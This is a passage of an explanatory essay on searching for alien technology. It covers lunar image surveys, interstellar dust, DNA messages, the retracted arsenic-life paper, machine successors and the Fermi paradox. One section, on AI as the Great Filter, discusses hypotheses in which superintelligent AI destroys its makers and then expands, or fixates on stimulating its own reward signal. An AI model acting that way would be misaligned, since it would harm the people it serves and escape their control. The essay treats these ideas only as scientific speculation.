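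| Apollo 16 lander | 18 | 1.2 million | 6.8 times | 10,000 |
| Volcanic pits | 7 | 420,000 | 239 times | 250 |
| Fresh craters | 12 | 520,000 | 327 times | 130 |

A person checking one patch a second would get through 10,000 in less than three hours, but every photograph in the Apollo 16 test was of the right place. The orbiter has now taken more than two million pictures, or about 128 billion patches. If a single unknown lander appeared in 20 of those pictures and the gain stayed at 6.8, a person would have to check nearly a billion patches for each hit, which would take about 130 years of full-time work. The network could process the whole collection in under eight months on one graphics card, so the obstacle is now false alarms rather than computing time.

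Both studies tested software on known objects and showed that it can pick out spacecraft better than chance. They provide very little evidence about whether there are alien objects on the Moon. Kelahan and colleagues hope to map anomalies across the whole Moon next.

Henrique, Sheikh and Fields (2026), in *Solar System Surface Technosignatures*, point out that nobody has yet set a quantitative limit on artificial structures on the surfaces of other worlds, though the pictures and methods exist. The arithmetic would be simple. If a search covers a fraction *f* of the surface, recognizes a fraction *ε* of the artefacts there and finds none, then at 95 per cent confidence the expected number on the whole surface is less than

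*N* = 3 / (*f* × *ε*)

A search of a quarter of the Moon that would recognize half of all landers gives a limit of 24. The fraction recognized, *ε*, is hard to estimate. Researchers can measure it for Apollo landers, but they have no 100-million-year-old quarry to test against. Henrique and colleagues suggest training software on human works that are visible from orbit, such as the Ziggurat of Ur and Inca farming terraces, alongside methods that assume less about the target. Training on human works would help find recent structures that resemble them, but the oldest of these examples is only a few thousand years old, so they can't show what a far older structure would look like.

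### Dust in a cubic metre of soil

In the 1990s Alexey Arkhipov suggested that fragments of alien technology could also reach the Moon without any visit, by drifting between the stars as dust and collecting on its surface. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, calculated what we could conclude if we examined every grain in a cubic metre of lunar soil and found nothing artificial.

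Alien dust on the Moon could come from the breakup of Dyson swarms, huge collections of solar collectors around stars. Starlight pushes the smallest fragments out of their home system, and grains about 0.3 micrometres in radius can survive between the stars for 100 million years or more. Most would vaporize on hitting the Moon, but the pressure of sunlight could slow up to about 0.3 per cent of them enough for some recognizable material to survive. Impacts stir the soil to a depth of about a metre over 4 billion years, so a cubic metre of surface soil contains roughly 3.5 billion years of arrivals.

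The expected number of artificial grains found is

*N* = *η* × *F* × *A* × *t*

where *F* is the number landing per square metre per year, *A* is the area sampled, *t* is the time the sample represents and *η* is the fraction that a search would recognize. If the search finds none, *N* is below 3 at 95 per cent confidence, since an average of 3 would produce zero only 5 per cent of the time. With *η* set to 1, at most about one such grain can have landed per square metre every 1.2 billion years. Working back to the source, Pinault and colleagues conclude that suitable Sun-like stars, about 1 per cent of all stars, release on average less than a tenth of Earth's mass in artificial dust over 10 billion years.

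That would exclude only engineering on an enormous scale. By their comparison, processing so much material would take about twenty heavy rocket launches every second for 10 billion years. If a complete swarm has the mass of Jupiter and all of it ends up as dust, fewer than about one suitable star in 4,000 could ever have lost one. The lightest possible swarm has a mass of only about 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, and the search would have almost no chance of detecting it.

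Pinault and colleagues acknowledge that setting *η* to 1 is optimistic. If only one grain in a hundred remained recognizable, the limit would rise from a tenth of an Earth mass to ten Earth masses for every suitable star.

The method is far more sensitive to dust spread deliberately over the Moon. If searchers found no grains one micrometre in radius, it would mean that at most about 0.4 kilograms of them had landed per billion years, assuming they were scattered evenly. If the grains were all in one patch of 100 square kilometres, though, searchers would need about 380,000 random samples to have a good chance of hitting it.

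This is a calculation, and nobody has done the search. A cubic metre of lunar soil weighs about 1.5 tonnes. The Apollo missions brought back only 382 kilograms of material, and laboratories prepare soil for electron microscopes a few milligrams at a time. Pinault and colleagues hope automated microscopes will eventually make the search practical.

### Messages in DNA

A genome is written in four chemical letters, so each letter can store two bits of information. Davies thought DNA was a good place for a message because living cells copy and repair it, and some genes have hardly changed in more than a billion years.

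But those genes are stable because most changes to them harm the organism, which leaves little room for a message. DNA with no function has plenty of room, but natural selection doesn't remove mutations there. If each letter had a one-in-a-billion chance of mutating per year, about 90 per cent would be unchanged after 100 million years and 37 per cent after a billion. A sender could add spare copies, but microbes tend to lose DNA they don't use. Davies's idea of a message in DNA is therefore more plausible for a fairly recent visit than for the very old ones he thought most likely.

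In 1979 Hiromitsu Yokoo and Tairo Oshima asked in the journal *Icarus* whether the DNA of the virus φX174 might be an alien message. Its genome, only about 5,400 letters long, was among the first that anyone had read in full. They arranged parts of it as a grid to look for a picture, and found none they could recognize. Their search covered only one genome and one way of writing a message.

*The "Wow! signal" of the terrestrial genetic code* (shCherbak and Makukov, 2013) makes a much bolder claim, that the genetic code may carry signs that somebody deliberately seeded Earth with life. The code is the table by which cells translate three-letter groups of DNA into amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Nearly all organisms share it, so it has probably lasted for billions of years. The paper reports arithmetical patterns in the numbers of protons and neutrons in the amino acids, and puts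 the odds of these arising naturally at less than one in 10 trillion.

That figure is hard to accept as stated. Researchers can group the code and add up its parts in many ways, so the odds mean little unless they choose the pattern before looking. The odds also depend on what natural evolution would produce, which nobody knows well. Biologists have proposed natural reasons for order in the code, such as chemical attraction between RNA and particular amino acids. Some of the patterns stand out only in decimal notation, which humans probably use because they have ten fingers.

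*SETI in vivo* (2017) tried to derive the patterns from a general method instead of finding them by trial and error. This was a reasonable response, but the paper applied the method to the same genetic code after the patterns were known, and there is no second standard code to test it on.

Davies also wanted a broad scan of public genome databases, a separate project that he and Wagner didn't report carrying out. A sensible first test of the scanning software would be to run it on the genome of the synthetic bacterium that Craig Venter's team announced in 2010, which contains researchers' names and several quotations. Software that missed those would be unlikely to detect an alien message.

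### The shadow biosphere and "arsenic life"

Davies also imagined that an alien expedition might have engineered populations of microbes to process minerals or produce energy, and left them behind as an artificial shadow biosphere. Scientists who look for unfamiliar microbes have been looking for natural ones. As *The Search for Alien 'Footprints'* notes, finding life with a separate origin wouldn't necessarily suggest that aliens were involved. Davies said in that 2011 article that if such life exists on Earth, scientists could find it within 20 years by taking the trouble to look.

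One way to look is to grow microbes in conditions where ordinary life should fail. Phosphorus is part of the backbone of DNA, and arsenic is chemically similar enough to take its place in some reactions, which is one reason it is poisonous. A team led by Felisa Wolfe-Simon, with Davies among the co-authors, collected bacteria from California's arsenic-rich Mono Lake and grew a strain called GFAJ-1 with plenty of arsenic and no added phosphorus. In December 2010 they reported in *Science* that the strain could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, apparently even in its DNA.

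Critics soon suggested contamination. The growth medium still contained about 3 micromoles of phosphate per litre as an impurity. If a cell's genome has 4 million pairs of letters, that is enough phosphorus for the DNA of more than 200 million cells per millilitre, though cells also need phosphorus for other things. Chemists also objected that DNA held together by arsenic should fall apart in water almost immediately.

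Two studies in 2012 tested the claim. *Absence of arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells* found no arsenate in the bacterium's DNA. Together, the studies suggested that the bacterium stores arsenic safely but doesn't depend on it, according to Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*.

*Science* retracted the original paper in July 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025), the editors found no fraud or misconduct but had widened their criteria for retraction to include papers whose experiments don't support their main conclusions. In a separate blog post, they blamed contamination. Most of the authors signed a letter of protest, standing by their data and arguing that disputes over interpretation are a normal part of science. One of them, Ariel Anbar, said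 they had answered the contamination argument in 2011 and that the 2012 studies hadn't faithfully reproduced their conditions. According to Horizons' *Dispute about retracting an article* (2026), he later conceded that the paper had been "a little fuzzy" and that this had let publicity and some of the authors push the claim too far.

The claim is almost certainly wrong, but whether a journal should retract an honest mistake is debatable. The chemist Steven Benner, who doubted the claim from the start, thought the paper should stay. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when it published the paper, asked why the authors had not done the obvious follow-up experiments in the years since.

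The failure is little evidence either way about whether a shadow biosphere exists. GFAJ-1 belongs to a well-known family of bacteria, so even a confirmed result would have shown an extraordinary adaptation in familiar life, not a second origin of life.

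## Machine successors and the Fermi paradox

Davies and Wagner expected any alien intelligence that still exists to run on machines. Dick made the fullest case for this in 2003. He estimated that the first intelligent species in our Galaxy could have evolved 4 to 5 billion years ago. Culture changes much faster than biology, so a technological civilization that survived for even a tiny part of that time could have redesigned its own minds.

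Dick thought civilizations would move from biological to machine intelligence because of what he called the Intelligence Principle. On this principle, the main force behind cultural change is the drive to preserve and improve knowledge and intelligence, so any society that can make itself more intelligent will do so. A society that held back would risk losing out to one that didn't. Dick expected hybrids of organism and machine within 1,000 years of a civilization's first computers, and machines to predominate after that. If the biological phase lasts 1,000 years and a civilization lasts a billion, only one civilization in a million is biological at any given time.

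The British cosmologist Martin Rees, who cites Davies, reached the same conclusion in his *Nautilus* magazine essay *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015). Evolution on another planet is very unlikely to have kept pace with evolution here. If it is behind, there is no technology to detect, and if it is ahead, it may be a billion years ahead. We would therefore be unlikely to detect an alien intelligence during the "brief sliver of time" when it was still organic.

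Neither argument needs every civilization to make the transition. If a fraction *s* of them do, and the biological and machine phases last *B* and *M* years on average, then

machine civilizations / biological civilizations = *s* × *M* / *B*

With *B* at 1,000 years and *M* at a billion years, machine civilizations outnumber biological ones 1,000 to one, even if only one biological civilization in 1,000 produces a machine civilization. But if machine civilizations last only 10,000 years, the same success rate leaves 100 biological civilizations for each machine one. The conclusion can hold despite a low success rate, but only if machine civilizations are long-lived, and nobody has any evidence about how long they last.

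Dick openly assumed that machines can match human intelligence, and he conceded that there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution even for Earth, the only known example. Moral objections might also stop a society from replacing itself with machines. Dick replied that such objections may lose their force over long periods, which is possible but cannot be checked.

Progress in AI since Davies wrote in 2010 has made it much easier to believe that a civilization could build machines as capable as itself. By late 2026, AI systems could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. To succeed their makers, machines would also have to maintain and reproduce themselves without their makers' industry, which none can yet do.

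### Why are no machines here?

The argument that aliens don't exist because they aren't here is usually named after Fermi, and Davies's article credits him with its conclusion. According to Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II*, Fermi only asked where everybody was, and supposed that interstellar travel wasn't feasible or that travellers had never found Earth. The argument came from Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*.

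Travel is a serious obstacle for living crews but much less of one for machines, which can tolerate vacuum and radiation and lie dormant for thousands of years. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler extended this argument to self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on to other stars. Their makers would have to build only the first few. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, Tipler thought such probes could fill the Galaxy in 300 million years.

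Copying would take little of that time. If every probe makes two more, 37 rounds produce over 100 billion, roughly one for each star in the Galaxy. Distance is the main limit, but even at 1 per cent of the speed of light, a probe could cross the Galaxy in 10 million years.

Energy doesn't look like a barrier either. Ivliev (2026) calculates in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at that speed would have 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about as much as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. The figure excludes losses at launch and the energy needed to stop, and nobody knows whether 10 kilograms could hold everything needed to start a factory. But a civilization with industry in space could supply the energy for even a probe 1,000 times heavier.

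Machine successors make the Fermi paradox harder to solve. The usual explanations for why biological aliens haven't reached us, that the journey is too long or too dangerous, mostly don't apply to machines. Dick anticipated this and wrote of an "AI version of the Fermi Paradox", though he thought machine psychology might also offer new explanations.

Carl Sagan and William Newman objected in 1983 that unrestrained replicators would be so dangerous that a wise civilization would never build them. That may be true of most civilizations, but it resolves the paradox only if it is true of all of them. If each civilization independently has a 99 per cent chance of refraining, the chance that ten will all refrain is about 90 per cent. For a thousand civilizations, it is about one in 23,000.

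### AI as the Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson coined the term Great Filter for a hypothetical step that almost nothing gets past on the way from lifeless matter to a galaxy-spanning civilization. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI could be this step. Computing advances faster than space travel, so a civilization would face superintelligent AI while it still lived on one planet, where a single disaster could destroy it. Garrett puts the typical lifetime of a technological civilization at 100 to 200 years.

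Garrett then applies the Drake equation. With optimistic values for the biological terms, it gives

*N* = 0.01 × *L*

so a lifetime of 100 to 200 years leaves only one or two communicating civilizations in the Galaxy at a time. This fits the silence, but so would many other explanations. Garrett notes that biologists often prefer values many orders of magnitude lower for the same terms, and with those the Galaxy would be nearly empty whether or not AI was dangerous.

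The optimistic version has a bigger problem. It implies that a new civilization appears every century, or 100 million over 10 billion years. If even one in a million left behind machines that spread, there would have been 100 expansions, any of which could have reached us. AI that destroys its makers can therefore explain the Fermi paradox only if it also perishes or stays at home almost every time.

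Gregory Lewis made this objection in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI). An AI that wiped out its makers and then went looking for resources would itself be the expanding, lasting life that we fail to see. Lewis quotes Hanson's remark that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

One reply is that we wouldn't see such an AI until it was nearly here. Light from the far side of the Galaxy takes 100,000 years to reach us, and machines travelling at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only about 100 years later. This explains why we don't see an expansion on its way, but if such expansions had been common for billions of years, one would probably have reached the Solar System before humans evolved.

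A better reply is that some AIs may have no interest in expanding. One that cared only about stimulating its own reward signal might never leave home. Garrett also suggests that AI-driven weapons could start a nuclear war that destroys both the machines and their makers before any AI can survive on its own. Either outcome could contribute to the silence, but it would have to be nearly universal to explain the silence fully. Garrett himself says that machine civilizations would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy, so the silence is hardest to explain if even a few of them survive.

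### Small, cold and quiet

Davies borrowed the physicist Frank Wilczek's word "quintelligence" for minds that run on quantum computers, and suggested that the most powerful minds in the universe might be of this kind. They could be small, use almost no energy and sit in the cold between galaxies. In that case, Davies wrote, their footprint would be "so modest that we would never spot it".

The attraction of the cold comes from the physics of computing. Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, start from Dick's Intelligence Principle and ask where a civilization devoted to processing information would want to live. The greatest number of bits it can process with energy *E* at temperature *T* is

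*I* = *E* / (*k* × *T* × ln 2)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A computer at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, could do about 110 times as much with the same energy as one at room temperature. Starlight also gets weaker towards the edge of the Galaxy, so Ćirković and Bradbury expect advanced civilizations to migrate outwards until matter becomes too scarce. Radio searches aimed at Sun-like stars nearby would miss them.

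Machines that can compute more in the cold have good reason to avoid the warmth of a star, but much less reason to cross the Galaxy. The energy densities that Ćirković and Bradbury give imply that a large black object drifting between the stars in our part of the Galaxy would cool to about 3.5 degrees above absolute zero. Moving from there to the coldest possible place would increase a machine's computing by less than 30 per cent. Cold machines might therefore be anywhere between the stars, including fairly near us.

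A machine that gets 110 times as much computing from each unit of energy has no obvious reason to use less energy, and if the Intelligence Principle holds, it should want more. Dick also thought that the desire for knowledge would draw machines to study young civilizations. Ćirković and Bradbury answer that territoriality and the drive to expand are products of biological evolution that machines needn't inherit. But if any machines copy themselves, those that copy and spread the most will become the most common, whatever their makers intended. Small, quiet minds may well exist, but they explain the silence only if there are no other kinds.

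### Visitors who left, and visitors nobody has noticed

Davies's article also offers a solution that suits his search much better, because it would account for the absence of living aliens and still give scientists something to find. In Hanson's economic model of interstellar migration, some communities settle down and others move on, with the fastest always at the frontier. Davies suggested that a wave of such migration might have passed through our part of the Galaxy long ago and left artefacts, industrial waste or mines behind. This doesn't explain why none of the communities that settle down chose the Solar System, with its abundant sunlight and asteroids.

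Ivliev argues that even cautious machines would send out probes as backups, in case of a disaster at home. They would do so if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a disaster that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, *V* is the value the civilization places on survival and *c* is the cost of the probes. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. Such probes would be small, mostly dormant and hard to see from a distance.

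The condition is too weak because it assumes that the backup works and does no harm. If *q* is the chance that it works and *H* is the expected harm, for example from copies that evolve into rivals, the condition should be *qpV* > *c* + *H*. Ivliev addresses the danger by supposing that replication would be slow and closely controlled. Some civilizations might still find the risk worthwhile, and the argument doesn't require that all of them do.

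Ivliev mainly concludes that old civilizations with self-sustaining machine industry probably never arose within reach of us. Otherwise, he says, some of their probes should be here. This conclusion would follow if we had searched well enough to find them, but Ivliev also expects expansion to be quiet and admits that a small, inactive artefact could be very hard to detect. Our failure to notice any probes supports his conclusion less if they are quiet.

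In *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011) set out a framework for estimating the completeness of searches and concluded that a small probe could hide in many places. In the early 1980s Robert Freitas looked for probes at the Lagrange points, where an object can stay in place with little effort, and found none. But as *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) points out, exploration of the Solar System as a whole is still very incomplete. The claim that "they aren't here" is therefore much safer for cities than for objects the size of a suitcase.

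Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, considers what a visiting probe would need. The Moon would be a good place to build copies, and a probe could make simple nuclear reactors there from local materials. These reactors would leave unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium-144 or barium-137. Such ratios are a better marker than the plutonium that Davies and Wagner suggested, because barium-137 is stable, and thorium and neodymium-144 last longer than the Moon has existed. Neodymium and barium also occur naturally, so searchers would have to rule out a geological cause for the ratio. Ellery thinks traces of mining on asteroids would be difficult to distinguish from the effects of natural processes.

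Ellery also suggests that a probe might have buried a gift on the Moon in exchange for what it used, perhaps a machine that can build anything. This idea rests on a guess about alien customs and gives scientists far less to go on than the isotopes do.

Even a confirmed artefact might not show where its makers came from. *Prior Indigenous Technological Species* (2017) points out that an earlier species from the Solar System, possibly from Earth, could have made it.

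### Does the silence show that machines never become conscious?

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, draws a bolder conclusion from the absence of machines: "Machines will not become conscious, otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe". Dougan, who thanks Davies for comments on an earlier draft, proposes that falling birth rates are the Great Filter. He projects that fewer than 10,000 people will be left by about the year 3000. He expects machines to take over much of the work as the population shrinks, but to stop when their makers are gone because they are only tools.

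The inference about consciousness fails because it assumes that machines must be conscious to colonize anything. Tipler's probes need only a program for travelling and copying themselves, and bacteria have spread across the Earth apparently without intending to. A conscious machine might also prefer to stay at home. If consciousness makes no difference to whether machines spread, their absence is not evidence about consciousness.

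The inference also depends on machine builders having existed within reach. Suppose the chance that any did is only 1 per cent. Then even if conscious machines always colonized and we always noticed, seeing none would lower the probability that machines can be conscious only from 50 to 49.7 per cent. If life or intelligence is extremely rare, an empty sky is almost no evidence about what machines can become.

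Dougan's filter has a similar weakness to Garrett's. For it to work, birth rates would have to fall below replacement, and stay there, in every group within every civilization. Even then, automated industry that can run without workers might well continue after the population has died out.

### How much the silence counts

All these ways out depend on how likely we would be to notice machines if they existed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the odds are even that machine successors exist within reach of us, and let *d* be the probability that we would have found them by now if they did. After a search that finds nothing, Bayes's rule gives the probability that they exist as

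*P* = (1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*)

If we had a 90 per cent chance of seeing them if they existed, the probability that they exist falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If that chance was only 1 per cent, the probability falls to 49.7 per cent, so the silence is almost no evidence against their existence. Hart and Tipler in effect assumed a high *d*, whereas *d* is close to zero for Davies's quintelligence.

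A mixture of the two is more realistic. If half of the initial 50 per cent belongs to conspicuous machines with a *d* of 90 per cent, and the other half to quiet ones with a *d* of 1 per cent, then after an unsuccessful search the probability is about 3 per cent for conspicuous machines, 32 per cent for quiet ones and 65 per cent for none. The unsuccessful search makes machines less likely overall, but any that do exist are probably quiet ones, which are harder to find.

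Davies used the strangeness of machine minds as a reason to look beyond radio, and their frugality as a reason why we might see nothing. A low *d* makes silence weak evidence against such machines, but it also limits the value of looking for them, which is awkward for his case. In the example with a *d* of 1 per cent, a search that repeated everything done so far, with the same independent chance of success, would have only about a one in 200 chance of finding anything. At those odds, only very cheap searches would be worthwhile by Davies and Wagner's own test of cost.

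Davies can partly answer this problem. Frugal minds may have had wasteful ancestors, and a mine or a waste dump could date from before their technology became so efficient. But those ancestors would still have had to come here and dig, build or discard things in ways that we could recognize. Finding footprints therefore depends mostly on visitors having had technology fairly like our own, although Davies's main complaint about SETI was that it models aliens on ourselves.
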